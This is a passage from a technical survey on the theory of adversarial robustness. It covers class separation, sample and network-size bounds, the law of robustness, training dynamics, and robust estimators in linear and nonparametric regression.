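Assuming that the classes are well separated restricts only how close they come to each other. They can have any shape, whereas a subspace assumption restricts where all the data lie. A distribution is r-separated if any two possible inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart in the norm that limits the adversary. A gap of 2ε between the classes is necessary for zero adversarial risk and essentially sufficient, because separation guarantees that a perfect robust classifier exists. Whether robust ERM finds such a classifier depends on the sample, the class of networks and the training algorithm.

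### A classifier built from distances

Let X₊ and X₋ be the sets of all possible inputs with labels +1 and −1, and let dist(u, X₊) be the distance from u to the nearest point of X₊. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, use the sign of

f(u) = ( dist(u, X₋) − dist(u, X₊) ) / (2r).

Suppose that x has the label +1 and the adversary moves it to a point u less than r away. Then X₊ is less than r away from u, because it contains x. By the triangle inequality, X₋ is more than 2r − r = r away from u. So f(u) is positive, and the classifier is still right. The same argument works for the label −1, so the standard and adversarial risks are both zero for every ε < r. The function f is also Lipschitz with constant 1/r, since moving u changes each distance by at most the length of the move.

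Accuracy and robustness therefore don't conflict on r-separated data when ε < r. (The Gaussian classes of the earlier examples are never r-separated, because normal distributions overlap everywhere.)

But the proof uses the complete sets X₊ and X₋, and a learner has only a sample. Robust ERM over a large class can return a much worse classifier. Suppose we start with any classifier that is right on all clean inputs but easy to fool, and change its answers within ε of each training point to that point's label. The new classifier has zero robust training error, so it is a robust empirical risk minimiser. It is still right on all clean inputs, because no input of the other class lies within ε of a training point, but away from the training points it is as easy to fool as before.

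### Measured distances between image classes

Yang and colleagues measured ℓ∞ distances between images with different labels in four data sets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The data sets include Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's photographs into a few broad classes, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The researchers also trained networks adversarially and attacked them with ten gradient steps.

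| Data set | ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Robust test accuracy | Robust gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 97.2% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 43.5% | 49.9 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 54.2% | 25.7 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 82.3% | 8.2 |

All the distances exceed 2ε. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to these tasks. The measurements support the claim that a robust classifier exists for these particular images, but they don't explain how well training works. The classes are about 7ε apart in both MNIST and CIFAR-10, yet the robust gap is 3 points for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10.

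The smallest distance in a sample can also overestimate, but never underestimate, the smallest distance in the distribution. For SVHN, the figure of 0.094 leaves out three of 73,257 images, including one picture that occurs twice with different labels. Restricted ImageNet has three such pairs and two very noisy images. Strictly, these two distributions are not separated, although the exceptions seem to be rare.

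Yang and colleagues suspected poor generalisation and added dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the robust test accuracy of TRADES from 54% to 62% and cut the gap between robust training and test accuracy from 33 points to 8. For plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy stayed at 43%, and the gap shrank from 50 points to 44 only because robust training accuracy fell.

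### How many training points cover the data

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) studies how many training examples a learner needs to guarantee the right answer everywhere within ε of the data. Each class is a surface of dimension k, possibly curved, in a space of d dimensions. The points within ε of the surface form a d-dimensional tube around it. The paper compares two learners, neither of which knows the surface. The nearest-neighbour rule gives every input the label of the closest training example. The other, which models adversarial training, is right within r of every training example and may answer anything elsewhere.

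If every possible input is within δ of a training example of its own class, then an attacked input u is at most ε + δ from a training example of its original class and at least 2r − ε from the other class.

- Nearest neighbours are right at u if ε + δ < 2r − ε, which means δ < 2(r − ε).
- The ball-based learner is right at u if ε + δ ≤ r, which means δ ≤ r − ε.

Nearest neighbours can therefore work with examples twice as far apart. The number of examples needed to cover a k-dimensional surface is proportional to (1/δ)^k, so doubling δ divides that number by 2^k.

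These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also analysed a case where the exact requirements are known. The classes are two flat, parallel k-dimensional plates a distance of 2 apart, so r = 1. The ball-based learner needs (2/√(1 + ε))^k times as many examples as nearest neighbours, a factor of at least 2^(k/2). For k = 14, the estimated local dimension of MNIST, and ε = 0.5, the factor is about 960.

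The comparison gives ball-based training an advantage by using balls of radius r, the largest that separation permits. Robust ERM normally uses radius ε. A point exactly ε above a spot on the plate that has no training example is more than ε from every training example, so balls of that radius around a finite sample cannot cover the tube.

The balls also fill very little of the tube. If training points lie on a flat 14-dimensional plate in 784 dimensions, in a grid just dense enough for balls of radius ε to cover the plate, then the balls fill at most about 10⁻¹¹ of the tube, by the volume formula of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) therefore replaces the balls with Voronoi cells. The adversary may move a training example to any point closer to that example than to any other, which makes adversarial training more like the nearest-neighbour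 rule.

Nearest neighbours are hardly practical, however. If the plates are 10 units wide in each of 14 directions and ε = 0.5, a simple volume count shows that each plate needs more than 10¹² examples. The result for ball-based training describes a learner with no inductive bias outside the balls, whereas robust ERM over a restricted class does have such a bias. A halfspace separates the two plates robustly, and since the adversarial VC dimension of halfspaces is d + 1, robust ERM over halfspaces gets within α of zero adversarial risk with a number of examples that grows linearly in d rather than exponentially in k.

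Learning a robust classifier can require more data than learning an accurate one, even when the best robust classifier is linear. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies distributions on which some linear classifier has zero adversarial risk and the diameter of the data is at most a constant times the gap between the classes. The linear classifier with the largest margin then has an expected standard risk of order 1/n, whatever the dimension d. For some of these distributions, every learner that returns a linear classifier has an expected adversarial risk of at least order d/n. The factor d disappears if ε is much smaller than the gap, because a slightly misplaced boundary still classifies the perturbed points correctly.

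### How large the network has to be

A network must be able to represent a robust classifier before any training method can find it. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that if ε is less than r/2, a ReLU network with about nd weights, up to logarithmic factors, can have zero robust error on n training examples. But low adversarial risk on the whole distribution can require a number of weights exponential in d, even if a linear classifier has zero standard risk.

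In their example, the first d − 1 coordinates form a grid. Each takes one of K = 1/(2r) evenly spaced values, and each grid position has an arbitrary label. The last coordinate is 1/2 plus a tiny amount if the label is +1 and 1/2 minus the same amount if it is −1. Different grid positions are at least 2r apart, so the classes are r-separated, up to the choice of norm and rounding. Without an attack, the last coordinate determines the label. But an adversary can set that coordinate to 1/2, so a robust classifier must infer the label from the grid position.

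If networks of a given size can do this for every labelling, their VC dimension is at least K^(d−1). If the classifier may be wrong at a tenth of the positions, the VC dimension is still at least 0.05 K^(d−1). The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows only polynomially with its number of weights, so some labelling requires a network with at least on the order of (1/(2r))^((d−1)/6) weights.

The sample size needed makes the example just as hard. With r = 0.1 and d = 20, the grid has 5¹⁹ positions, about 2 × 10¹³. If their labels are random, the training examples carry no information about the labels at positions they don't occupy. Every learner, whatever the size of its network, then has an expected adversarial risk of at least 1/2 on those positions. Separation alone therefore can't guarantee that any method learns a robust classifier from a realistic sample.

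For data on a k-dimensional surface, Li and colleagues replace the exponent with one of order k log d in the upper bound. The lower bound for an ℓ∞ attack becomes, up to a constant,

( 2r √(d/k) )^(−k/2).

This bound is exponential in k for fixed d/k and small r, but not very large for familiar data. At the usual attack radii, it is about 11,000 weights for CIFAR-10 (k = 35, r = 8/255). For MNIST (k = 14, r = 0.1), the expression in brackets is above 1, so the bound is uninformative. Both results for surfaces also count only perturbations that stay on the surface, so they leave out the perpendicular attacks that Melamed and colleagues studied.

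Li and colleagues conjecture that robust test accuracy is low because practical networks cannot express robust classifiers. The theorem concerns the worst labelling of a very large grid, and nobody has shown that photographs resemble this case. Yang and colleagues constructed networks that were both accurate and robust on some of their image sets, but this is evidence only about those finite sets.

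Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li connected the two size requirements in work presented in 2025. They start with an accurate classifier of moderate size and add only about nd weights to correct its answers around the training points. The resulting network is accurate and has zero robust training error, but it can still fail under attack on new inputs. It is a network version of the bad minimiser described above, and it can be exponentially smaller than a robust classifier.

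### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate the size of a model to its smoothness. Labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise, with σ² the average variance of y given x. A model f from a class with p parameters of bounded size fits the training data better than the noise should allow, with a mean squared error of at most σ² − τ. Then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

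(τ/σ) √(nd/p),

up to logarithms. A model with just enough parameters to fit the labels, p ≈ n, has a Lipschitz constant of order √d. Keeping the constant bounded as d grows takes about nd parameters.

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. Under isoperimetry, an L-Lipschitz function of a random d-dimensional input rarely differs from its average by much more than L/√d. Uniform distributions on spheres have this property, as do normal distributions scaled so that samples have a typical length of 1.

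The proof idea is easiest to see with random labels ±1. An L-Lipschitz function cannot often be near +1 and also often near −1. By isoperimetry, at least one of these events has probability below about e^(−d/L²). One fixed function therefore fits n random labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters behaves like about e^p separate functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so for one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L².

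About nd parameters are also enough, because a model can store every training input and its label and output a sum of smooth bumps, one per example. This takes n(d + 1) numbers, and the Lipschitz constant stays bounded if the inputs are far enough apart.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. For an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts between 1 and 10 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments measure adversarial risk under ℓ∞ attack, while the law concerns training error and smoothness in the ℓ2 norm.

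The noise assumption is a larger obstacle here. On r-separated data the input determines the label, so σ² = 0 and no model can fit the data better than the noise level. The law then gives no lower bound, and a small model may well be smooth and accurate. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the hard-to-classify part of real data as noise, but this interpretation does not follow from the theorem.

Later results change the assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove lower bounds of order √(n/p) and n^(1/d) for arbitrary distributions on a bounded region. The first bound loses the factor d because isoperimetry is not assumed, and the second is 1.004 before constants when n = 50,000 and d = 3,072. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, extends the rate √(nd/p) to distributions with heavier tails, mixtures of unequal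 components, predictors with several outputs, and dependent samples.

Peter also gives explicit constants, which he does not try to optimise. With n = 50,000, d = 3,072, an isoperimetry constant of 1, τ = 0.7 and a failure probability of 5%, his version of the original law guarantees a Lipschitz constant above 1 only for models with at most 66 parameters, even under the most favourable bounds on the parameters. The law describes how the required number of parameters grows with n and d, but its proven constants are far too weak to determine that number for an actual network.

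In classification, the relevant quantity is the distance to the decision boundary. Peter reports a result by von Berg and co-workers (2026) for a finite class of e^p classifiers, with p ≥ n. If a classifier from this class fits all n examples, its expected distance to the boundary is at most of order p/(n√d). Keeping this distance from shrinking as d grows requires p of order n√d, which is less than the nd in the regression law. A large model can still fail to be robust. Among the models Bombari and colleagues studied in 2023, networks with random, untrained features were non-robust at any size, while another type of model met the law once p was of order nd.

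### From smoothness to robust generalisation

Bubeck and Sellke called the relation between the law and robust generalisation a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, give a partial answer for squared loss. Let R̂ be the clean training error of an L-Lipschitz model. An attack of radius ε changes the model's output by at most Lε, so the robust training error is at most (√R̂ + Lε)². On new data, no model can have an expected error below the noise level σ². Hence

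robust generalisation gap ≥ σ² − (√R̂ + Lε)².

With σ² = 0.25, R̂ = 0.04 and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The bound is larger for smoother models, because a smooth model that fits the noise also has a low robust training error. A large gap therefore does not prove that a model is fragile, since it can also come from fitting noise smoothly.

More and colleagues then combine this inequality with a Rademacher complexity upper bound on the gap to get a lower bound on L. For models with small robust loss, the lower bound depends on ε as well as on n and d. It is informative only if τ exceeds 2C n^(−1/d), where C depends on d. Even with C = 1, this would require more than 2^3072 examples for data with 3,072 coordinates. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound, so it remains unknown whether low adversarial risk needs a large network, as smooth fitting of noise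 does.

### Proofs that follow training

The results so far either establish which classifiers exist or apply to every classifier that fits the data. Another line of work analyses how a network changes as gradient descent trains it on data with a simple structure that is not given to the network.

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) studies a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained on sparse data. Each input is a sum of a few perpendicular features, out of d possible ones, plus noise, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of the features' coefficients. The paper proves that ordinary training gives each hidden unit the right features plus small amounts of many others, which it calls a dense mixture. The mixture hardly matters on clean inputs, where few features are active, but an adversary can exploit it by changing all the features slightly at once. Adversarial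 training removes most of the mixture and makes the network robust.

Sparsity helps because a hidden unit with a threshold can ignore an inactive feature. Suppose d = 10,000 and 25 features of strength 0.2 are active, so that the input has length 1. If all the weights in the label rule are ±1, the weighted sum typically has size 1. A linear classifier adds up all 10,000 features, so an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε can change its score by 100ε, and ε = 0.01 is usually enough to flip it. If all the hidden units in a network ignore inactive features, the perturbation acts mainly on the 25 active ones and changes the score by about 5ε, so flipping it takes an ε of about 0.2. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that linear models cannot match the network's robustness on such data. This advantage depends mainly on sparsity, since the thresholds would have nothing to remove if all features were active at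 once.

Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, study a two-layer convolutional network with a smoothed ReLU, trained on images made of patches. Each class has a robust feature, which is strong but appears in few patches, and a non-robust feature, which is weak but appears in many. With ordinary gradient descent, the network mainly learns the non-robust feature, while adversarial training suppresses that feature and strengthens the robust one. This is a non-linear counterpart of the Gaussian example with one strong and a hundred weak coordinates. The result depends on the signal dividing cleanly into these two kinds of feature, with the robust one too strong for the attack to erase.

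Their 2025 work proves a less favourable result. The data again consist of patches, with one true feature and otherwise noise, and a two-layer convolutional network again trains on perturbed examples. The network first learns part of the true feature, then fits the noise in individual training images. It ends with low robust training error and good clean accuracy but high adversarial risk, even though a robust classifier exists. The attack leaves little of the true feature, so memorising noise reduces the loss more easily. Whether this kind of training learns a robust rule or memorises the sample thus depends on the strength of the feature relative to the attack.

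In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi, Bartlett and Srebro (2023) study ordinary training on data that form K tight clusters, each with one label, whose centres are nearly perpendicular. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, classifies new examples accurately but is not robust. When the centres are scaled to length 1, a perturbation of order 1/√K is enough to make it misclassify examples, although another network of the same type can withstand perturbations of constant size.

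Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, trace this weakness to the activation function. With ReLU units, training tends to merge all the centres of a class into one direction. For perpendicular centres μⱼ of length 1, the network then behaves like

[ Σ x·μⱼ over the + clusters ]₊ − [ Σ x·μⱼ over the − clusters ]₊,

where [·]₊ is the positive part. At a + centre the score is 1. An adversary can lower it by moving against all the + centres and towards all the − centres at once, and a perturbation of length 1/√K brings it to zero. With K = 100, this length is 0.1.

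If each unit instead raises its output to a higher power p, the units tend to align with individual centres. The score becomes a sum of terms ±([x·μⱼ]₊)^p. Small movements towards many wrong centres now add up to very little, and for any p ≥ 2 the shortest successful perturbation has length 0.71, whatever K is. This is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier can do better. Min and Vidal prove how the units align early in training. They conjecture that the fully trained network has this form, and their experiments support this. Both results depend on the centres being almost perpendicular, and neither uses adversarial training.

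Exact robust ERM avoids the weakness on such clusters. Suppose that any two inputs from one cluster are at most η apart, and that the network class contains a classifier with zero robust training error at radius ε > η. Robust ERM then returns a classifier that is correct everywhere within ε of every training point. Any new input from a cluster with at least one training example lies within η of that example, so the classifier is correct everywhere within ε − η of the new input. With 100 equally likely clusters, about 520 random examples are needed on average to hit every cluster. This is the covering argument of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, except that tight clusters need only one example each, whereas a surface needs exponentially many in its dimension. The learner does not have to know the clusters or their number, but training has to produce a classifier that is correct at every point of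 every training ball, which a gradient attack on a network cannot certify.

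## Estimators that are told the structure, compared with robust ERM

Robust ERM doesn't need information about clusters if they are tight enough. Knowing other kinds of structure can help a learner much more, and one can calculate how much in linear regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a label. For this setting, theory gives both a formula for the best robust coefficients and lower bounds on the error of every estimator.

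### The best robust coefficients

Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, assume that y = x·θ₀ + noise, where x follows N(0, Σ) in d dimensions and the noise has standard deviation σ. An ℓ2 adversary can move x by up to ε. They compare the prediction with the noise-free value x·θ₀, so the adversarial risk is

R(θ) = average over x of max { ((x + δ)·θ − x·θ₀)² : ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }.

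The error inside the square is x·(θ − θ₀) + δ·θ. By moving x along θ or against it, the adversary can always increase the size of this error by ε‖θ‖₂. Let A be the standard deviation of x·(θ − θ₀), and let c = √(2/π) = 0.798, the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. Squaring the worst error and averaging gives

R(θ) = A² + 2cεA‖θ‖₂ + ε²‖θ‖₂².

A is smallest at θ = θ₀, while ‖θ‖₂ is smallest at zero. The minimiser is a compromise of the form that ridge regression produces,

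θ* = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Σθ₀,

where λ depends on ε, Σ and θ₀. Shrinkage starts only when ε exceeds c‖θ₀‖₂/√(θ₀·Σ⁻¹θ₀). Below that radius λ is zero, and the true coefficients are also the most robust ones. From ε = √(θ₀·Σ²θ₀)/(c√(θ₀·Σθ₀)) upwards, the best predictor is θ* = 0, which ignores the input.

For Σ = I, the two thresholds are 0.80 and 1.25. At ε = 1 the formula gives λ = 1, so the best robust coefficients are half the true ones. If ‖θ₀‖₂ = 1, they have a standard risk of 0.25 and an adversarial risk of 0.90, compared with an adversarial risk of 1 for either θ₀ or zero.

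When the inputs are correlated, θ* can have non-zero coefficients where θ₀ has none. For example, if two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and θ₀ = (1, 0), the formula gives θ* = (0.47, 0.13) at the radius where λ = 1. The second coordinate has no effect on y, but it carries some information about the first, and spreading the weights makes the predictor harder to attack.

### What sparsity is worth

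Xing and colleagues then bound the expected squared distance between θ* and any estimate of it. If all d coefficients may matter, no estimator can guarantee an error below the order of

(σ² + ‖θ₀‖₂²) · d/n.

Now suppose that at most s coefficients are non-zero, and that the correlation between coordinates dies away with the distance between their positions. Specifically, the covariances of any coordinate with those more than m places away add up to at most a constant times m^(−a). The lower bound becomes the larger of

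σ² s(1 + log(d/s))/n and ‖θ₀‖₂² n^(−2a/(2a+1)).

With d = 1,000, s = 10, n = 2,000 and unit noise, the leading terms are 0.5 for the dense model and 0.028 for the sparse one, with constants omitted. (The dense theorem assumes that d log²n/n tends to zero, so these numbers only illustrate the formulas.)

The other sparse term is the error from estimating Σ. For ‖θ₀‖₂ = 1 it is 0.006 at a = 1, but 0.11 at a = 0.2, where it is larger than the error from finding the coefficients. Ordinary regression has no such term. Without noise or an attack, least squares recovers θ₀ exactly once n reaches d. The robust coefficients also depend on Σ whenever λ is positive, so their error stays above zero even when σ = 0.

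### Estimating in two stages

The formula for θ* suggests an estimator that resembles the plug-in classifier for Gaussian classes.

1. Estimate θ₀ and Σ by standard methods. For a sparse model, use the Lasso for θ₀ and an estimator of Σ that exploits the decay of the covariances. For a dense model, use least squares and the sample covariance.
2. Put both estimates into the formula for θ*, with λ computed from them.

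The method uses sparsity only in stage 1, which is convenient because θ₀ is sparse and θ* need not be. A sparsity penalty on the robust coefficients would therefore push them towards the wrong target. Xing and colleagues prove that the dense version attains an error of order d/n. The sparse version has an error of order σ² s log d/n plus (‖θ₀‖₂² + σ²) n^(−2a/(2a+1)), which matches the lower bound if d > s^c for some fixed c > 1.

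In a simulation with d = 300, n = 200, ten non-zero coefficients and ε = 1, the best possible adversarial risk was 0.78. With Σ known, the two-stage estimator reached 0.99 when it started from the Lasso and 2.71 when it started from least squares. Predicting zero for every input would have given 1.89.

A false assumption can hurt an estimator far more than a true one helps it. In a further simulation with ε = 2, Xing and colleagues supplied the true θ₀ and varied only the estimate of Σ.

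| True covariance | Best possible | Sample covariance | Sparse estimator of Σ | θ₀ without shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 2.98 | 3.07 | 3.03 | 4.00 |
| Dense | 1.89 | 2.06 | 4.88 | 4.00 |

Assuming a sparse covariance lowered the adversarial risk by 0.04 when the covariance was sparse, but raised it by 2.8 when the covariance was dense. In the dense case, the estimator did worse than one that ignores the adversary.

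### What follows for robust ERM

None of these theorems or simulations is about robust ERM. The dense lower bound applies to every estimator, including robust ERM, but only for the least favourable θ₀, so it does not settle whether robust ERM does better when θ₀ is sparse. Xing and colleagues cite other work for the claim that learning without sparsity information is inconsistent in high dimension. The gap between 0.5 and 0.028 measures the value of the sparsity information, not the error of any particular learner without it.

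When the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variances, ℓ2 robust ERM misses the sparse rate for every choice of ε. Its objective depends on θ only through the predictions xᵢ·θ and the length ‖θ‖₂, so rotating all the inputs rotates the solution. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of the inputs, so robust ERM has the same expected error for every θ₀ of a given length, whether θ₀ has ten non-zero entries or a thousand. That error can't be below the lowest average error that any estimator can achieve over all directions of θ₀. For ‖θ₀‖₂ = 1, σ = 1 and n/d = 2, the ratio in the example, this average is about 0.41 when d is large, while estimating θ₀ as zero gives an error of 1. Rescaling the output of robust ERM doesn't help, because the same argument applies.

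Robust ERM also has a different target from the estimators that are told the structure, and more data cannot remove this difference. It compares its predictions with the noisy y, because x·θ₀ is not observed. With Gaussian noise, A in the risk formula then becomes √(A² + σ²), which is flat at θ = θ₀, so any positive ε causes shrinkage. For example, with Σ = I, ‖θ₀‖₂ = 1, σ = 1, ε = 0.5 and unlimited data, robust ERM returns 0.52 θ₀, although θ* = θ₀ at this radius. Its adversarial risk as Xing and colleagues define it, measured against x·θ₀, is 0.50, twice the optimum of 0.25. The ranking reverses when the risk is measured against the noisy y, with 1.76 for robust ERM and 2.05 for θ₀.

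### When the attack norm supplies the sparsity

The symmetry argument fails for an ℓ∞ attack, because a cube looks different after a rotation. An ℓ∞ adversary can change the prediction x·θ by any amount up to ε‖θ‖₁, and the worst change increases the size of the residual rᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ·θ. The worst-case squared error is therefore (|rᵢ| + ε‖θ‖₁)², and the robust ERM objective is

(1/n) Σ rᵢ² + 2ε‖θ‖₁ · (1/n) Σ |rᵢ| + ε²‖θ‖₁².

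The Lasso minimises (1/n) Σ rᵢ² + λ‖θ‖₁. Apart from an extra term ε²‖θ‖₁², which is small when ε is small, ℓ∞ robust ERM is a Lasso whose penalty λ equals 2ε times the average absolute residual. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) found in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that the two methods gave almost indistinguishable coefficients on a data set of 442 diabetes patients.

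The automatic penalty has a practical advantage. The Lasso needs a λ proportional to the noise level, which is usually unknown. In robust ERM the residuals grow with the noise and raise the penalty by themselves, so the right ε does not depend on σ. Let X be the n × d matrix of inputs and ξ the vector of noise terms. If ε exceeds 3‖Xᵀξ‖∞/‖ξ‖₁, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that

(1/n)‖X(θ̂ − θ₀)‖₂² ≤ 8ε‖θ₀‖₁ ( ‖ξ‖₁/n + 10ε‖θ₀‖₁ ).

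Multiplying the noise by ten leaves the required radius unchanged, since ξ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For Gaussian noise and bounded inputs, the radius and the bound are both of order √(log d/n). One can approximate the radius by replacing ξ with a randomly drawn artificial noise vector. On a set of wheat genomes, this approximate radius did about as well as a Lasso with its penalty chosen by a full cross-validation search.

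Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, obtain a faster rate for sparse θ₀. They assume more coefficients than examples and the restricted eigenvalue condition, which says that X does not nearly cancel any vector concentrated on s coordinates. If

ε ≥ 2‖Xᵀξ‖∞/‖ξ‖₁,

then (1/n)‖X(θ̂ − θ₀)‖₂² is at most a constant times s ε². With ε = 5.5 √(log d/n), this condition holds with high probability, and the error is of order s log d/n. No estimator can improve on that by more than a logarithmic factor. The learner gets there without knowing s, which coefficients are non-zero, or even that θ₀ is sparse. For comparison, a hundredfold increase in n divides the bound of Ribeiro and colleagues by 10 and this one by 100.

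Both bounds concern the error at the unperturbed training inputs, so they show that adversarial training can produce an accurate model but do not directly bound its adversarial risk. They also treat ε as a tuning parameter that shrinks as n grows, whereas a real adversary's budget stays fixed. A fixed ε satisfies Xie and Huo's condition once n is large enough, but the bound s ε² then stops decreasing as n grows.

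The usable range for ε can be narrow. Suppose d = 10,000, n = 2,000, σ = 1, the inputs are independent standard normals, and ten coefficients equal 0.316 while the rest are zero, so that ‖θ₀‖₂ = 1. The condition of Xie and Huo typically requires ε to be at least 0.22. By another result of Ribeiro and colleagues, robust ERM returns the zero vector once ε reaches ‖Xᵀy‖∞/‖y‖₁, which is about 0.32 here. The closed-form choice 5.5 √(log d/n) is 0.37, so it produces a predictor that ignores the input. The theorem still holds because its constants are large. It bounds half the average squared error by 676, whereas the zero vector achieves about 0.5.

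Too small a radius has the opposite effect. When d > n and X has full rank, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that for every ε up to a positive threshold, robust ERM fits the training data exactly, noise included, and picks the exact fit with the smallest ‖θ‖₁. The change to an exact fit is abrupt, and the reason is easiest to see under ℓ2 attack with a single example that has y = 1 and ‖x‖₂ = 1. Along θ = tx with t between 0 and 1, the worst-case error is (1 − t) + εt. This is linear in t, so its minimum jumps from t = 1, an exact fit, to t = 0 as ε passes 1. The Lasso and ridge regression approach an exact fit only as their penalty tends to zero.

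The perturbation norm acts as a structural assumption in these results. The cube's faces line up with the input coordinates, and the learner benefits if θ₀ is sparse in those coordinates. If θ₀ is sparse only after a change of basis, or not at all, the ℓ1 penalty has no such advantage. Other perturbation shapes encode other assumptions. Xie and Huo divide the coordinates into groups and limit the ℓ2 size of the perturbation within each group. With equal limits, the worst-case error contains ε times the sum of the ℓ2 norms of the coefficient groups. This is the penalty of the group Lasso, which sets whole groups of coefficients to zero. Their error bound improves on the ordinary ℓ∞ bound when the relevant coefficients come in suitable groups. However, someone has to choose the groups, so the learner is still given the structure through its perturbation set.

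### A few relevant directions

Sparsity restricts which coordinates affect the response, while a multi-index model allows any k directions to affect it, in any non-linear way. The average of y given x is g(u₁·x, …, u_k·x), where the perpendicular directions u₁, …, u_k and the function g are unknown. The inputs can fill all d dimensions, unlike in the latent model of Javanmard and Mehrabi, but the average response depends only on their projections onto these k directions.

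Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025) prove in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* that a robust predictor needs only these k projections under ℓ2 attack and squared loss. They assume that the response and the relevant projections are jointly independent of the rest of the input. They prove the result by replacing any predictor f with h, its average over the irrelevant part of the input.

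1. Forbid the adversary to touch the irrelevant part. This can only lower the risk of f.
2. Make the adversary choose its perturbation without seeing the irrelevant part. This can only lower the risk further.
3. For each such perturbation, the irrelevant part is now independent noise in the output of f. Averaging it out cannot increase the mean squared error, and the result is h.
4. Perturbing the irrelevant part has no effect on h, so the restricted adversary does as much harm to h as an unrestricted one.

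The independence assumption is essential. Suppose y = x₁ and the other coordinates are near copies of x₁. Although x₁ alone determines y, a robust predictor should use the copies, because their average is harder to attack than x₁. The same happens in the latent model with d copies of one factor.

The theorem suggests training a network with one hidden layer in two phases. Ordinary training on clean data first finds the relevant directions and stores them in the first layer. Robust ERM then fits only the second layer. To compete with the best polynomial of a fixed degree, the robust phase needs on the order of max(1, ε)^(4(q+1))/α² examples, where α is the permitted excess risk and q depends on the degree and the type of hidden unit. This expression does not contain d. For quadratic predictors and ReLU units, q = 1, so doubling ε from 1 to 2 multiplies the number of examples by 256.

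The number of examples needed to find the directions still grows with d. With Gaussian inputs and a fixed target accuracy, the total is of order d for one direction and a polynomial g, and of order d² for a class of polynomials in several directions. Only the number of extra examples needed for robustness is independent of d. The guarantee also assumes that the learner solves the inner maximisation exactly, which Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues leave to future work.

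There is no comparable theorem for robust ERM on the whole network. In experiments with d = 100, k = 1 and ε = 1, adversarial training of both layers from a random start gave considerably higher adversarial test error than training that started from the true direction. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues suggest that robust training of all layers can fail to reduce the dimension. These experiments are evidence about gradient training with limited data, however. If the class contains the averaged predictor h, the exact minimiser of the population risk does as well as the two-phase method could at best.

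### Smooth functions

Nonparametric regression assumes only that the true function f is smooth, not that a finite list of coefficients determines it. The smoothness β is roughly the number of derivatives f has. For β ≤ 1, f changes by at most a constant times ‖x − z‖^β between any two inputs x and z. The inputs are spread fairly evenly over the cube [0, 1]^d.

Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, measure the largest error over all inputs and all permitted perturbations. Suppose first that the learner knows f and receives the perturbed input x′. The original input x could be anywhere within ε of x′, so f(x) could lie anywhere between the smallest and largest values of f in that neighbourhood. The best answer is the midpoint of these values, and its worst error is half their difference. For f(x) = |x| and ε = 0.1, the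 best answer at x′ = 0 is 0.05 instead of f(0) = 0.

A learner that doesn't know f can estimate it by a standard method and then take the midpoint for the estimate. Let a be the largest error of the standard estimate, on average over samples, and b the unavoidable error when f is known. The two-step estimator has an adversarial risk of at most a + b. Conversely, the adversarial risk of any estimator is at least its own standard risk and at least b. Since a + b is never more than twice the larger of a and b, the minimax adversarial rate is the sum of the standard rate and the largest possible b:

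(log n/n)^(β/(2β+d)) + ε^min(1, β).

The midpoint step improves only the constant, not the rate. At a perturbed input x′, an ordinary estimate differs from f(x′) by at most its largest error, and f(x′) differs from f(x) by at most 2b. So any estimator with the optimal rate for the largest error already has the optimal adversarial rate. In one simulated case with 200 examples, the midpoint step lowered the adversarial risk from 0.0273 to 0.0221. A ridge-type version of the standard method, which Peng and Yang use to approximate adversarial training, reached 0.0271. They attribute this poor result to the penalty, which limits variation within each local fit but not between neighbouring fits. The result is therefore weak evidence about adversarial training.

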